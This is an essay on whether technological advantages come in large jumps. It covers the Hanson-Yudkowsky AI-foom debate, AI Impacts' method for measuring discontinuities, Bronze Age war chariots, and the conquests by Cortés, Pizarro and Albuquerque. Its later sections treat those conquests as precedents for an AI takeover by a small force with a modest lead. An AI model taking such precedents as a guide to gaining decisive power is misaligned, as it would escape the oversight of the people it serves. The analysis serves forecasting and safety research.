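# Historical cases of lumpy technological advantage, and whether they generalise

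## What makes a technological advantage lumpy, and how a jump is measured

A technological advantage is lumpy when a few large steps account for much of the total gain. Accountants use the word in much the same way. A charity's equal monthly rent payments are smooth, while a large donation that comes once in five years is lumpy. The wiki page *Lumpiness* collects this and other uses from business and economics, and discusses how uneven a distribution has to be before the word applies. Nobody seems to have set a cut-off, so lumpiness is a matter of degree.

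Most technologies improve in small steps. People who think large steps matter point to the exceptions, above all the atomic bomb, which in 1945 multiplied the energy in a given weight of explosive about two-thousandfold in a single step. The historical argument is about how rare such steps are and how much advantage they give whoever takes them first.

### Where the question came from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length, on a blog they then shared, about whether one AI project could quickly pull far ahead of all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. In a post of 16 November 2008, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of an ordinary product, such as a lawnmower, and listed factors that affect how far the best firm gets ahead of the rest. One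 was "lumpy design". The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the wider the gap between competitors. Other factors narrow the gap, such as leaks of information, which let rivals copy the leader, and trade in parts, which lets firms share in each other's gains.

Hanson's view, which AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises, is that innovation mostly consists of lots of little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while. Yudkowsky replied, in a live debate in 2011, that the history of technology is full of cases where one team got a very long way ahead of another. Hanson's answer was that those teams were ahead on something relatively narrow. (Hanson later kept this question apart from a neighbouring one, in the post *How Lumpy AI Services?*: a task can also be lumpy, in the sense that splitting it among several suppliers would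 be inefficient, and that has no direct bearing on whether the inventions behind it came in big steps.)

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, members disagreed about whether the American atomic monopoly of 1945 would have qualified. One thought the United States could have struck Soviet cities and rebuilt its stock of bombs before the Soviet Union could regroup. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, much of its army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold also changes over time, since a technology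 that could have given its owner control of the world in the year 1000 might not do so now.

### A jump in what?

People who cite the same historical case often mean different kinds of jump. One is a jump in a technical metric such as speed, weight or temperature. Another is a jump in production or use, when people suddenly make or buy far more of something. A third is a sudden gain in one party's power over others. Each can happen alone, so evidence of one is not enough to infer another.

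The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was a technical jump that gave its owners no advantage over their rivals. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat, and no ship exceeded its length until 1899, but it lost money. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), its American venture brought in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, while interest alone cost $5,000 a day. No fleet of similarly large ships followed.

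Use can jump while performance improves smoothly and no competitor gains an advantage. Suppose the range of aircraft grows by three per cent a year. In the year when it first exceeds the width of an ocean, air traffic across that ocean goes from nothing to thousands of passengers. If every airline can buy the same aircraft, none of them gains on the others.

The Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century come close to a jump in power without a jump in the underlying technology or resources. Steppe riders had used stirrups and composite bows for centuries. *On Overhangs and Technological Change* attributes the Mongols' success to being the first to combine all the ingredients of a steppe empire, including social ones such as manoeuvre warfare and the wish to conquer. They did not need stronger bows than anyone had made before, or a sudden increase in the number of horses.

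Even the size of a purely technical jump depends on the measure used. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the atomic bomb about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive. It finds no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though it describes that evidence as weak. A bomber crew concerned with weight and a treasury concerned with cost could reasonably disagree about how large a technical step the bomb was.

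### Sizing a jump in years

Of the three, only the jump in a metric has anything close to an agreed measure, which comes from AI Impacts, a research group that set out to test the historical side of the AI argument. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump above a metric's past trend, and measures it by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure.

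The researchers first choose a progress metric, a quantity they track over time, such as price per pound or speed across the Atlantic. They then collect its record values and their dates. For cotton gins, the candidates include cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of workers injured, and a new gin might sharply improve one of these and leave another unchanged. The researchers exclude metrics that someone could deliberately construct to contain a jump, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries from one grocery to one researcher's street, over the period when that researcher's household discovered it was the cheapest place to buy seltzer.

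The size of a jump can be measured in years of progress. For each new record, the previous rate of progress is the average rate between the last record and some earlier one. Dividing the new gain by that rate gives the number of years the gain would have taken at the previous pace. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives the size of the jump.

Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new device reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate would have taken 100 years, and it took 5. The discontinuity is therefore 95 years:

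(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

The subtraction at the end can reduce a large jump to zero. If the 600-unit record had stood for a hundred years before the 800-unit device appeared, there would be no discontinuity, because a century's worth of progress would have taken a century. AI Impacts accepts this consequence. A metric can therefore be very lumpy without registering discontinuities, because the method detects departures from a trend, and the trend itself can consist of lumps. For example, if a metric rises by 100 units every fifty years, always in a single step, it registers no discontinuities once the pattern is established, since each step delivers exactly the fifty years of progress that the trend predicts.

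AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It excludes a metric's first increase from zero. Otherwise, the first Xootr scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of Xootr scooters, though it was unimportant. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defends this exclusion by arguing that an important new kind of machine would also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

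### When the trend is a curve

The 95-year answer depends on treating past progress as linear. Many technologies improve exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. Their yearly gain grows as the metric rises, so a given jump is worth fewer years.

At 600 units, a gain of 2 units a year is a third of one per cent. At that percentage rate, the metric would take about 86 years to grow from 600 to 800, because ln(800/600) ÷ ln(1 + 2/600) ≈ 86. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of about 81 years. This is modestly below the 95 years given by linear growth, but it assumes that growth was always a third of one per cent. AI Impacts uses the average rate between the first and last points of its chosen period. If the record had climbed from 100 units to 600 over 250 years, the average gain would also be 2 units a year, but the equivalent constant growth rate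 would be about 0.72 per cent. The new device would then be only 35 years ahead.

| How the past trend is read | Years of progress in the jump | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2 units a year | 100 | 95 years |
| Exponential, 0.33% a year | 86 | 81 years |
| Exponential, from 100 to 600 units in 250 years | 40 | 35 years |

The device and the last record are the same in every row, but the researchers have to choose which row to use. AI Impacts has rules for this. It treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when a case is ambiguous. It recognises a new, faster trend only at its third point, so that a single jump does not immediately count as one.

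The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress, as the *Great Eastern* shows. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest battleships as a stand-in. If their tonnage grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of its time. But their growth rate was increasing, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, fits the records well enough to remove every discontinuity of more than ten years among the battleships. On that curve the *Great Eastern*, a ship of 1858, was 11 years early. That is the most the curve allows, because it predicts ships of unlimited size by about 1869.

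The hyperbola fits the data up to the 1860s but cannot hold immediately afterwards. The exponential avoids this problem, but it produces repeated jumps in a series that was accelerating fairly regularly. The figure of "four hundred years ahead" therefore depends on both the ship and the curve it is compared with, and the curve is less certain.

This is why AI Impacts marks some of its discontinuities as robust, meaning that the earlier trend is clear enough to put the new point outside any plausible continuation. A researcher decides this by judgement, and the label excludes many cases. One is the count of books produced in Western Europe between 600 and 1800, which has data points fifty or a hundred years apart, four of them more than a century ahead of trend. With data that sparse and noisy, a point a hundred years off the line is not very surprising. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress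 in history* still lists the *Great Eastern* among its ten events that are both large and robust, though a reader who accepts the hyperbolic trend might dispute that.

### Thresholds, overhangs and diffusion

Smooth progress on a metric can still lead to a sudden change in the world through a threshold effect, in which a technology becomes much more useful once it passes a minimum level, as when an aircraft's range becomes long enough to cross an ocean. Yudkowsky's example in 2011 was a telephone number, since dialling 90 per cent of the digits correctly does not connect the call. Thresholds complicate Hanson's case because a technology that needs thousands of small insights and no large one may still achieve almost nothing until the last of them is in place. *Lumpiness* raises this possibility, and evidence about the size of individual innovations cannot rule it out.

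An overhang is a stock of existing resources that a new technology can use at once. For the Mongols, the overhang was the people, horses and open land of Eurasia. Hanson granted in 2011 that one technology, the computer emulation of a scanned human brain, could combine an overhang with an all-or-nothing threshold. An emulation that is almost right does not work at all, and if computing is already cheap when one first works, its makers can run a great many copies immediately. Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive at that point. A more general reason to doubt that overhangs cause large jumps is that resources seldom lie idle. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing a great jump because, as AI Impacts observes, each machine already has a player that is only slightly worse.

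Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users, firms or states, tends to increase a jump in use but reduce a jump in power, because a weapon that everyone has adopted gives no one an advantage. According to *On Overhangs and Technological Change*, a slightly better weapon may spread from one army to the next before its inventor can defeat anyone with it. Hanson explained the great transitions of the past in a similar way in his debate with Yudkowsky. Latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains because they could copy the pioneers, while chimpanzees gained nothing from human culture because they could not copy it.

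## War chariots in the second millennium BC

The light war chariot is among the oldest weapons cited as a sudden military advantage. People near the Ural Mountains were burying chariots with their dead around 2000 BC, and by 1300 BC the kings of Egypt, Anatolia and Syria measured their military strength in chariots. The popular story that the first owners of chariots overran neighbours who fought on foot is probably partly true, but this took a long time, and the neighbours who mattered most soon had chariots too.

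### What had to come together

Wheels were already old by the second millennium BC. *Chariots in the Eurasian Steppe* (Lindner 2020) dates heavy wagons with solid disc wheels to 3500 BC or earlier in western Eurasia, where oxen pulled them, mostly to carry goods. A chariot had only two wheels, made of wood with a few spokes, and was pulled by a pair of horses. *From the Eurasian Steppes to the Roman Circuses*, a review of early horse breeding, estimates that chariots raised the speed of travel across the steppe from two miles an hour to ten.

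That gain needed several things at once. Horses outrun oxen only if the load is light enough to pull at a run, so there was little point in harnessing them to the old wagons. The horses also had to accept the harness and the driver had to be able to steer them, because a light car at a gallop was otherwise dangerous to everyone aboard. *The Story of the Horse*, an article in *Archaeology* magazine, attributes the spread of horses in Near Eastern warfare to spoked wheels together with all-metal bits, which gave drivers more control.

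The driver was busy controlling the horses, so a second man had to do the fighting. He needed a weapon with some reach, because an enemy close enough to hit with a sword could spear the horses. The composite bow suited this role because it was short enough to handle easily in a cramped chariot. Its makers glued horn and sinew to a wooden core, which let it shoot as hard as a much longer plain bow. The archaeologist Brian Fagan, cited in the *Archaeology* article, thinks Bronze Age chariots served mostly as mobile platforms for archers.

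The war chariot depended on complementary changes, the new skills, organisation and equipment that a technology needs before it becomes useful. Without an archer, it was a fast way to move one man, and without trained horses it was a small cart. Most of the advantage therefore came when the last part was in place, although none of the parts was a large advance by itself.

The size of the technical jump depends on the metric. Chariots were five times as fast as the ox wagons that had been in use for some fifteen hundred years, an enormous gain for wheeled vehicles. But they may not have made land travel any faster, because a person on a horse could already keep up with a chariot. Pinheiro, in *The Sintashta cultural particulars and the origin of the war chariot*, reports a similar argument against the chariot's usefulness on the steppe, that a rider did better without one in snow, high grass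 and deep mud. The chariot added a place to stand and shoot while someone else drove. Late Bronze Age armies made almost no use of riders, and artists of the period seldom drew them.

### The price

The archaeologist Stuart Piggott estimated that one chariot team needed eight to ten acres of good grain land. The historian Robert Drews used the figure in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993), according to a 1994 review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*. At that rate, the 3,500 chariots that the Hittite king could field at Kadesh in 1274 BC would have needed 28,000 to 35,000 acres, or around fifty square miles, to feed the horses alone.

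Palace clerks at Pylos, in Greece, kept clay tablets that list at least two hundred pairs of wheels and a purchase of wood for 150 axles. Drews concluded that a typical palace of the late thirteenth century BC had chariots in the low or middle hundreds, and he estimated between five hundred and a thousand for Knossos, on Crete. The Knossos tablets list two batches of arrows, 6,010 and 2,630, which he interpreted as chariot ammunition at forty arrows a team. That would supply 216 teams, so either the palace had more arrows elsewhere or it could have sent out only a fraction of its chariots at once.

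Chariot horses also needed long training. The Hittite archives contain a manual by Kikkuli, a horse trainer from the kingdom of Mitanni in northern Syria. It gives daily instructions for feeding, trotting and galloping over half a year or more. Crews needed practice too, and in Mitanni the chariot warriors formed an aristocracy, the *maryannu*.

Villages, small towns and hill peoples could not afford chariots, so a court with chariots probably kept its advantage over these groups longest. The expense protected it much less against another rich court, because a king with land and grain could buy horses and hire a horse trainer like Kikkuli.

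### Steppe graves and Anatolian seals

The earliest good evidence of chariots comes from the Sintashta culture, whose people built fortified settlements south-east of the Urals. They dug parallel slots in the floors of some graves to hold a chariot's wheels. The wood has mostly gone, but a few slots preserve the imprint of spokes.

Radiocarbon alone dates one of these graves, at the cemetery of Kamennyj Ambar-5, to between 1970 and 1770 BC, which is too wide a range to show whether steppe chariots came before or after Near Eastern ones. Lindner narrowed it by ordering the cemetery's graves by changes in the style of pots and of cheekpieces (the studded discs at the ends of a horse's bit), then using a statistical model to discard dates that conflicted with that order. This left a range of 1950 to 1880 BC. The first pictures of spoked-wheel vehicles in the Near East, on cylinder seals from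 Kültepe in central Anatolia, date from about 1900 BC, so the steppe grave is at least about as old as the seals. An older-looking grave at Sintashta itself also has spoke imprints, which persuaded Lindner that people there began building chariots towards the end of the third millennium.

Scholars still dispute where the chariot was invented. Mary Littauer and Joost Crouwel, specialists in ancient vehicles, traced it back to Mesopotamian wagons, which first had disc wheels and later had wheels braced by a cross-bar. Pinheiro reports the view that steppe chariots were crude copies of Near Eastern ones, made for display. *The Evolution of Antler and Bone Cheekpieces from the Balkan-Carpathian Region* objects to comparing radiocarbon dates from the steppe with historical dates from the Near East, which is a fair objection when the argument depends on a few decades.

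For the question of lumpiness, how soon others had chariots matters more than who built the first one. People more than two thousand kilometres apart had much the same vehicle within a century or so of each other. Either the idea spread quickly or several groups were close enough to invent it independently, and neither suggests that anyone held a long monopoly.

### The horse itself

Horses took longer to supply than the rest of the bundle, and ancient DNA now gives a fairly detailed account of how breeders did it. *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (Librado, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared 273 ancient horse genomes and traced modern domestic horses to one population in the western steppe, especially around the lower Volga and Don. Its descendants appeared outside the steppe, in Bohemia, on the lower Danube and in Anatolia, between about 2200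 and 2000 BC. By 1500 to 1000 BC they had replaced nearly all the local horses of Eurasia.

The horses in the Sintashta chariot graves belong to this line. But some of its horses found beyond the steppe are older than any known chariot, so Librado and colleagues think that riding drove the first spread and chariots contributed later. They also found signs of strong selection near two genes. In other species, one affects the back and the other affects fear and aggression, which would fit breeding for sturdier, calmer horses.

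*Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* (Librado, Tressières and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, used 475 ancient genomes to estimate when people took control of horse breeding. Around 2200 BC the average time between horse generations fell from 7.4 years to about 3.5, so breeders were using younger animals. They were also mating close relatives, which wild horses avoid. The breeding population grew about 13.7-fold within thirty generations.

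Librado and colleagues call this expansion sudden, and it is sudden relative to the more than ten thousand years their genomes cover. Spread evenly, the growth was about nine per cent a generation, or about one per cent a year at the conventional eight years a generation that they used to date the boom.

Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, dispute that the change was even that sudden. They argue that people, including the Yamnaya herders who lived on the steppe from about 3200 to 2600 BC, managed, milked and rode several lines of horse long before 2200 BC. Their evidence includes changes in Yamnaya skeletons of the kind that habitual riding causes, and horse-milk proteins in the dental tartar of two individuals. They are partly defending their own earlier findings. They also criticise the genetic case against early riding for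 relying on four horses from the Corded Ware culture of central Europe, all from a single ritual site in Bavaria and quite possibly from a single event.

Both sides accept that one line of horses spread very quickly after about 2200 BC, but they disagree about how much riding came before it. If Anthony and colleagues are right, people had a thousand years or more of practice with horses before the chariot appeared, and its builders were adding a vehicle to existing skills. That would make the chariot easier to explain and its horses much less of a breakthrough.

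### Who gained, and for how long

The most one-sided gains may have come early and in places without writing. Librado and colleagues connect the Sintashta culture's warriors and fortified settlements with conquests that, over the following centuries, replaced almost the whole human and horse population of the central Asian steppe. They do not try to separate the effect of chariots from the effects of riding, herding or drought.

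They suggest that chariots spread differently further south and west, where trainers and chariot builders travelled with the horse trade, so courts could acquire chariots without first being defeated by an army that had them. Texts, seals and clay models show chariots in the Levant during the Middle Bronze Age, roughly the first half of the second millennium. The archaeologist Aaron Burke, quoted in The Jordan Times, thinks this evidence justifies considering a military role for chariots, though he finds no direct evidence of their use in sieges.

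Egypt comes closest to the popular story. The Hyksos, a dynasty of Levantine origin, ruled the Nile delta from about 1650 to 1550 BC, and older histories said they conquered it with chariots. Most archaeologists now think that Levantine families had lived in the delta for generations before some of them took power. The Hyksos probably did have the chariot before their Egyptian rivals at Thebes. *Hyksos Importations into Egypt*, a 1947 chapter, lists it among the first things the Thebans adopted from them. The Thebans had driven the Hyksos out by about 1550 BC, so the lead lasted a century at most. Within another century, the Egyptian king Thutmose III defeated a coalition of Canaanite and Syrian princes at Megiddo and captured 924 of their chariots.

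Mitanni lasted a little longer as a great power, from about 1500 BC to about 1340 BC. Its chariot aristocracy dominated the smaller states of Syria and held off Egypt, but not the Hittites of Anatolia, who had their own chariots and the help of Mitanni's horse trainers.

By the time the Hittites and Egyptians fought at Kadesh, in Syria, neither had a significant advantage in equipment. Drews thought Ramesses II probably had about as many chariots as the Hittites, who had 3,500. The battle ended without a clear winner, the Hittites kept the town, and the two kingdoms signed a peace treaty some fifteen years later.

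| Date BC | Occasion | Chariots |
|---|---|---|
| About 1750 | Siege of Salatiwara, in Anatolia | 40 teams of horses |
| About 1457 | Megiddo | 924, captured by Egypt |
| 1274 | Kadesh | 3,500 Hittite, and probably as many Egyptian |
| 853 | Qarqar, in Syria | 2,002 Assyrian against 3,900 |

The numbers come from royal inscriptions, whose writers had good reason to exaggerate, and they describe different armies. Still, the growth from 40 teams to 3,500 chariots took nearly five hundred years, an average of just under one per cent a year. For most of that time, the main effect of adding chariots was that rivals added them too.

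### Did infantry end the chariot's reign?

Drews's book is mainly about how this period ended. Within forty or fifty years around 1200 BC, almost every significant city or palace in the eastern Mediterranean burned, and many were abandoned for good. Drews attributes the destruction to a change in how men fought.

He first had to show that chariots had decided battles until then. In his reconstruction, lines of chariots charged each other while their archers shot at the opposing horses, since losing a horse put a chariot out of action. Foot soldiers ran alongside to kill the wounded. Kings kept little proper infantry because they needed it only for sieges and rough country.

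Then, on his account, raiders from outside the kingdoms learned that a swarm of men on foot could beat a chariot army, some of them while serving in the kingdoms' own forces. They carried long slashing swords of a type from central and northern Europe, and javelins, which they could throw while running so that the archers had to shoot at moving targets. Once the chariots had lost, the kingdoms had no other force to defend them.

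If this is correct, the end of the chariot age was lumpier than its beginning, and it needed hardly any new technology. Drews ruled out iron as the cause. Only about three per cent of weapons in the twelfth century BC were iron, and he did not think the new metal changed warfare much. The discovery was mostly tactical, so anyone with javelins and some courage could use it, and it could spread by word of mouth.

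No surviving text describes raiders on foot defeating a chariot army, and Drews acknowledged that parts of his reconstruction were guesses. Lorenz and Schrakamp note in *Hittite Military and Warfare* that no description survives of how a Hittite battle went, and they treat foot soldiers alongside chariot troops as a major part of the army. The Egyptian inscriptions about Kadesh give the Hittites 37,000 infantry, more than ten for each chariot, which seems like a lot if they were only runners supporting the chariots. But the same inscriptions place those men beside their king while the chariots fought, so Kadesh does not disprove Drews's account.

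A battle that Drews relied on heavily is harder to reconcile with his theory. In 1208 BC a Libyan king named Meryre invaded Egypt with an army much like the one Drews describes, including auxiliaries from the northern Mediterranean. The Egyptians won, and afterwards they counted 9,111 captured swords. About ten thousand of the invaders died. Drews held that the defeat somehow advertised the new way of fighting, but it is hard to see how, and the BMCR reviewer made the same objection.

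Littauer and Crouwel (1996) disputed Drews's account of Greece in *Robert Drews and the Role of Chariotry in Bronze Age Greece*. They had long held that Greek chariots were a mark of rank and carried warriors to the fighting, where the men got down and fought on foot. Greece is hilly, and its Bronze Age art hardly ever shows an archer in a chariot. If Littauer and Crouwel are right, chariots never dominated Greek battles, and no infantry revolution is needed to explain why they stopped doing so.

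Chariots also remained in use elsewhere. According to *The End of the Bronze Age*, another review of Drews, from the Center for Online Judaic Studies (COJS), nearly six thousand chariots took part in the Qarqar campaign of 853 BC, three and a half centuries after infantry had supposedly made them obsolete. The Assyrians brought 2,002 chariots and 5,542 horsemen, while their opponents had about half as many horsemen as chariots. The review attributes the end of the chariot in the Near East more to better cavalry than to javelins. Assyrian carvings of that century indirectly support this. They show horsemen working in pairs, with one man holding both sets of reins while the other shoots, so they could fight as a chariot crew did without the expense of building a chariot.

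For Greece, the reviewer reverses Drews's order of events, arguing that the palaces burned first and chariots disappeared because the wealth that had maintained them was gone. The reviewer also faults Drews for passing over signs of drought, such as low water in the Nile, Tigris and Euphrates. Drews's picture of chariots as mobile archery platforms has held up better than his account of how they were defeated, at least for Egypt and the Near East. Even there, we can only guess how far chariots decided battles without infantry.

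### Battles, reigns and centuries

Chariots could bring sudden disaster in a single battle. Ramesses' scribes describe 2,500 Hittite chariots bursting into an Egyptian division on the march and scattering it, even though the Egyptian army had plenty of chariots of its own. Men on open ground who had never faced chariots would have done worse. Better-documented encounters of that kind took place when Cortés and Pizarro took horses to the Americas.

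The change could still look abrupt to a particular court. Thebes went from facing chariots to fielding them within a few reigns. But the advantage vanished over the same timescale, because a rich court needed only horses, craftsmen and a few years of grain to field its own.

Chariots came as a shock at each frontier, but these shocks were spread across eight centuries. They came into regular use in Egypt about four hundred years after the Sintashta graves, and reached China only around 1200 BC.

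*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) examined military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. It used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records, to sample 373 polities, meaning independent political units of any size from a village to an empire. These polities had occupied 35 areas around the world, each about a hundred kilometres across. The researchers recorded which of 46 military technologies each polity used, and combined the answers into one score covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications.

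One theory they wanted to test comes from the economist Michael Kremer and the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who proposed that technology grows as

dT/dt = kNT

Here T is the level of technology, N is the population of the world and k is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives each of them more to build on. Turchin and colleagues compared this explanation with others by estimating how well conditions in one century predicted a region's score in the next.

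The best predictor by far was the region's own score a century earlier. The next strongest was the combination of iron and cavalry, then world population, then cultural similarity to regions with advanced weapons, then connectivity, measured by proximity to the Silk Routes. Farm productivity had a weaker effect that did not hold in every check. Without past scores or neighbours' scores, the remaining factors still accounted for 72 per cent of the variation. State size and the sophistication of government, money and record-keeping had no detectable effect.

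Turchin and colleagues had expected large states to do better and call the result somewhat surprising, but it fits the chariot fairly well. Small groups at the edge of the steppe were among the first to have chariots, and big kingdoms acquired them through their contacts. Larger kingdoms could field more chariots, but the Seshat score does not record quantity, so a polity with forty would score the same as one with 3,500.

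World population cannot explain why one state was ahead of another, because it is the same for every state in a given century. It predicts how fast the whole field moves. The method also shows only that one thing came before another, not that the first caused the second, and it does not distinguish invention from adoption or from conquest by a better-armed neighbour.

The hundred-year steps matter most here. If the Hyksos led Thebes by eighty years, a study with one observation per century could miss it. Turchin and colleagues find that the leading regions advanced together at a fairly regular, almost linear pace from about 3000 BC, but there could still have been a great many short, sharp leads that rivals closed before the next observation. Latecomers tended to catch up fast once they had joined the network. Arabia still had only small polities when it adopted much of the Eurasian military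 package around 300 AD, as trade drew it towards Persia and Rome, and a few centuries later it was the centre of an empire.

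## Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso: conquest with a modest lead

Most kingdoms that faced chariots could copy them because they traded with people who already had them. The peoples of the Americas had no such contact with Europe, Asia or Africa before 1492. Within forty years, Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men had captured the rulers of the two largest empires there. In the same period, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took several rich ports on the Indian Ocean from opponents who also had cannon.

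The best-known comparison of the three is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). He argued that a small force with a modest lead in technology and some skill at diplomacy can take over far larger societies. He warned readers that he was not a historian, and he took his facts from Wikipedia, so his figures need checking before use.

### The three campaigns

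Kokotajlo writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Those figures are about right: Bernal Díaz, a soldier on the expedition who wrote a memoir decades later, remembered 508 soldiers, about a hundred sailors and 16 horses. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000. On the way there, Cortés fought some of the local peoples and allied with others, above all Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. He entered the capital as a guest in November 1519, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months.

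In 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out by night, with heavy losses. They came back in May 1521 with a large army of local allies, and the city fell in August after a siege.

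Francisco Pizarro marched into Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses (Subrahmanyam and Parker, *Arms and the Asian*, 2008). The Inca emperor, Atahualpa, had just beaten his brother in a civil war for the throne. He agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca and came with an unarmed escort of several thousand. The Spaniards ambushed them, captured Atahualpa and spent months issuing orders through him before they killed him. They then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions. Manco Inca, their puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

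Albuquerque had much more help from home. In *Rulers of India*, a biography from the 1890s, the historian H. Morse Stephens counts fourteen ships and 1,500 soldiers that reached him in 1510 alone. Earlier that year Albuquerque had captured Goa, on the west coast of India, and lost it again to Yusuf Adil Shah, the sultan of Bijapur. He spent the monsoon trapped in its harbour while his men starved and deserted. In November he returned, stormed the city and ordered the killing of its Muslim inhabitants, including children. In 1511 he took Malacca, the centre of the spice trade, on the Malay Peninsula.

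Kokotajlo's estimate that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers is slightly low for these two battles. Kokotajlo is also wrong that Albuquerque had completed a plan to seize the region's strategic ports by 1513. Albuquerque's attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in March of that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

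| Battle | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goa, November 1510 | 1,700 soldiers, 28 ships | Many, number unknown | No more than 4,000 |
| Malacca, 1511 | 1,400 men, 18 ships | 600 Javanese, once he held the city | Unknown, in a city of about 100,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | Almost none | An unarmed escort, with an army nearby |

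The figures for Goa and Malacca come from Stephens, and those for Tenochtitlan from Kokotajlo. The ranges for Tenochtitlan are so wide that we cannot tell which side had more men. At Goa, the defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by less than two and a half to one, even before counting Albuquerque's local troops. Cajamarca was the only case in which a tiny European force faced a huge empire almost alone.

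### Weapons that opponents had never met

Aztec warriors fought with wooden swords edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. Obsidian is as sharp as steel, but it breaks against metal, and warriors needed room to swing these swords. Men with steel swords could stand close together and fight all day with the same blade. Steel armour also helped, though less than people often think. In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo noted that many Spaniards swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

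Horses probably mattered more. Before reading William Prescott's 1840s histories of the two conquests, Kokotajlo wrote down a prediction that steel armour would prove the most important technology. Afterwards he ranked horses first, then armour, steel weapons and guns (Kokotajlo 2020, *predictions questions about conquistadors*). Riders could break up a formation on open ground and reach the commanders behind it. Foot soldiers can stop a charge with a dense formation of long pikes. The Aztecs had wood for pikes, but they had never needed to train men to hold such a formation against horses. They tried to learn during the war and never quite managed it.

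An arquebus, an early handgun, took two minutes to reload, according to Kokotajlo, so most of the killing was done with swords and lances. Guns were useful for frightening people who had never heard one, and cannon could knock down barricades. At Tenochtitlan the Spaniards also used 13 brigantines, small sailing warships, on the lake around the city, where the Aztecs had some 400 canoes. A shipbuilder in the expedition directed their construction. Kokotajlo thinks the brigantines may have been necessary for victory. In Peru, ships played no part in the fighting.

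None of this was new in Europe. In ACOUP's *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part IV* (2021), a blog post about a strategy game, the military historian Bret Devereaux points out that a Roman legion or a Chinese army of fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages, if it could have crossed the ocean. He puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World in military technology. He therefore regards the conquest as overdetermined, with any one of several causes, including disease, horses, steel and disciplined formations, enough to bring it about. That is probably too strong for Mexico, where the Spaniards had all of these except disease by the summer of 1520 and were nearly annihilated.

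Kokotajlo calls the same lead modest. The two descriptions are compatible, because the gap was enormous in years but much smaller in what one soldier could do to another. An armoured Spaniard could still die from a stone or an arrow. The gap had also opened gradually, over millennia in which the two hemispheres had almost no contact. The range of European ships then increased abruptly, a threshold effect that let Europeans use the whole accumulated advantage at once.

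The advantage of novelty faded where people had time to adapt. Four years after Cajamarca, Manco's generals destroyed four Spanish columns, largely by trapping them in mountain gorges where horses could not charge.

### Cannon against cannon

The one real Portuguese novelty around the Indian Ocean was heavy guns on ocean-going ships. In 1500 the king of Portugal instructed a fleet bound for India to keep its distance from hostile ships and use its artillery. Subrahmanyam and Parker describe a battle off the Malabar Coast in 1502, in which 18 Portuguese vessels met an Indian fleet of about 90, sailed through it in a line with every gun firing, then turned round and did it again. The Portuguese aimed their big guns at the waterline and their small ones at masts and people. The Indian ships had many guns, but all were small and did no structural damage.

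That degree of superiority lasted about six years. In 1508, at Chaul, a fleet from Egypt and Gujarat beat a Portuguese fleet that was short of gunpowder, and a heavy gun holed the Portuguese commander's ship at the waterline. The Portuguese defeated the same Egyptian force a year later, but mainly because its Gujarati allies abandoned it. Both sides used artillery at Goa in 1510. By 1513 Albuquerque was telling his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany. Gunners from Turkey and Egypt, and European deserters, had spread the skills as they moved between employers.

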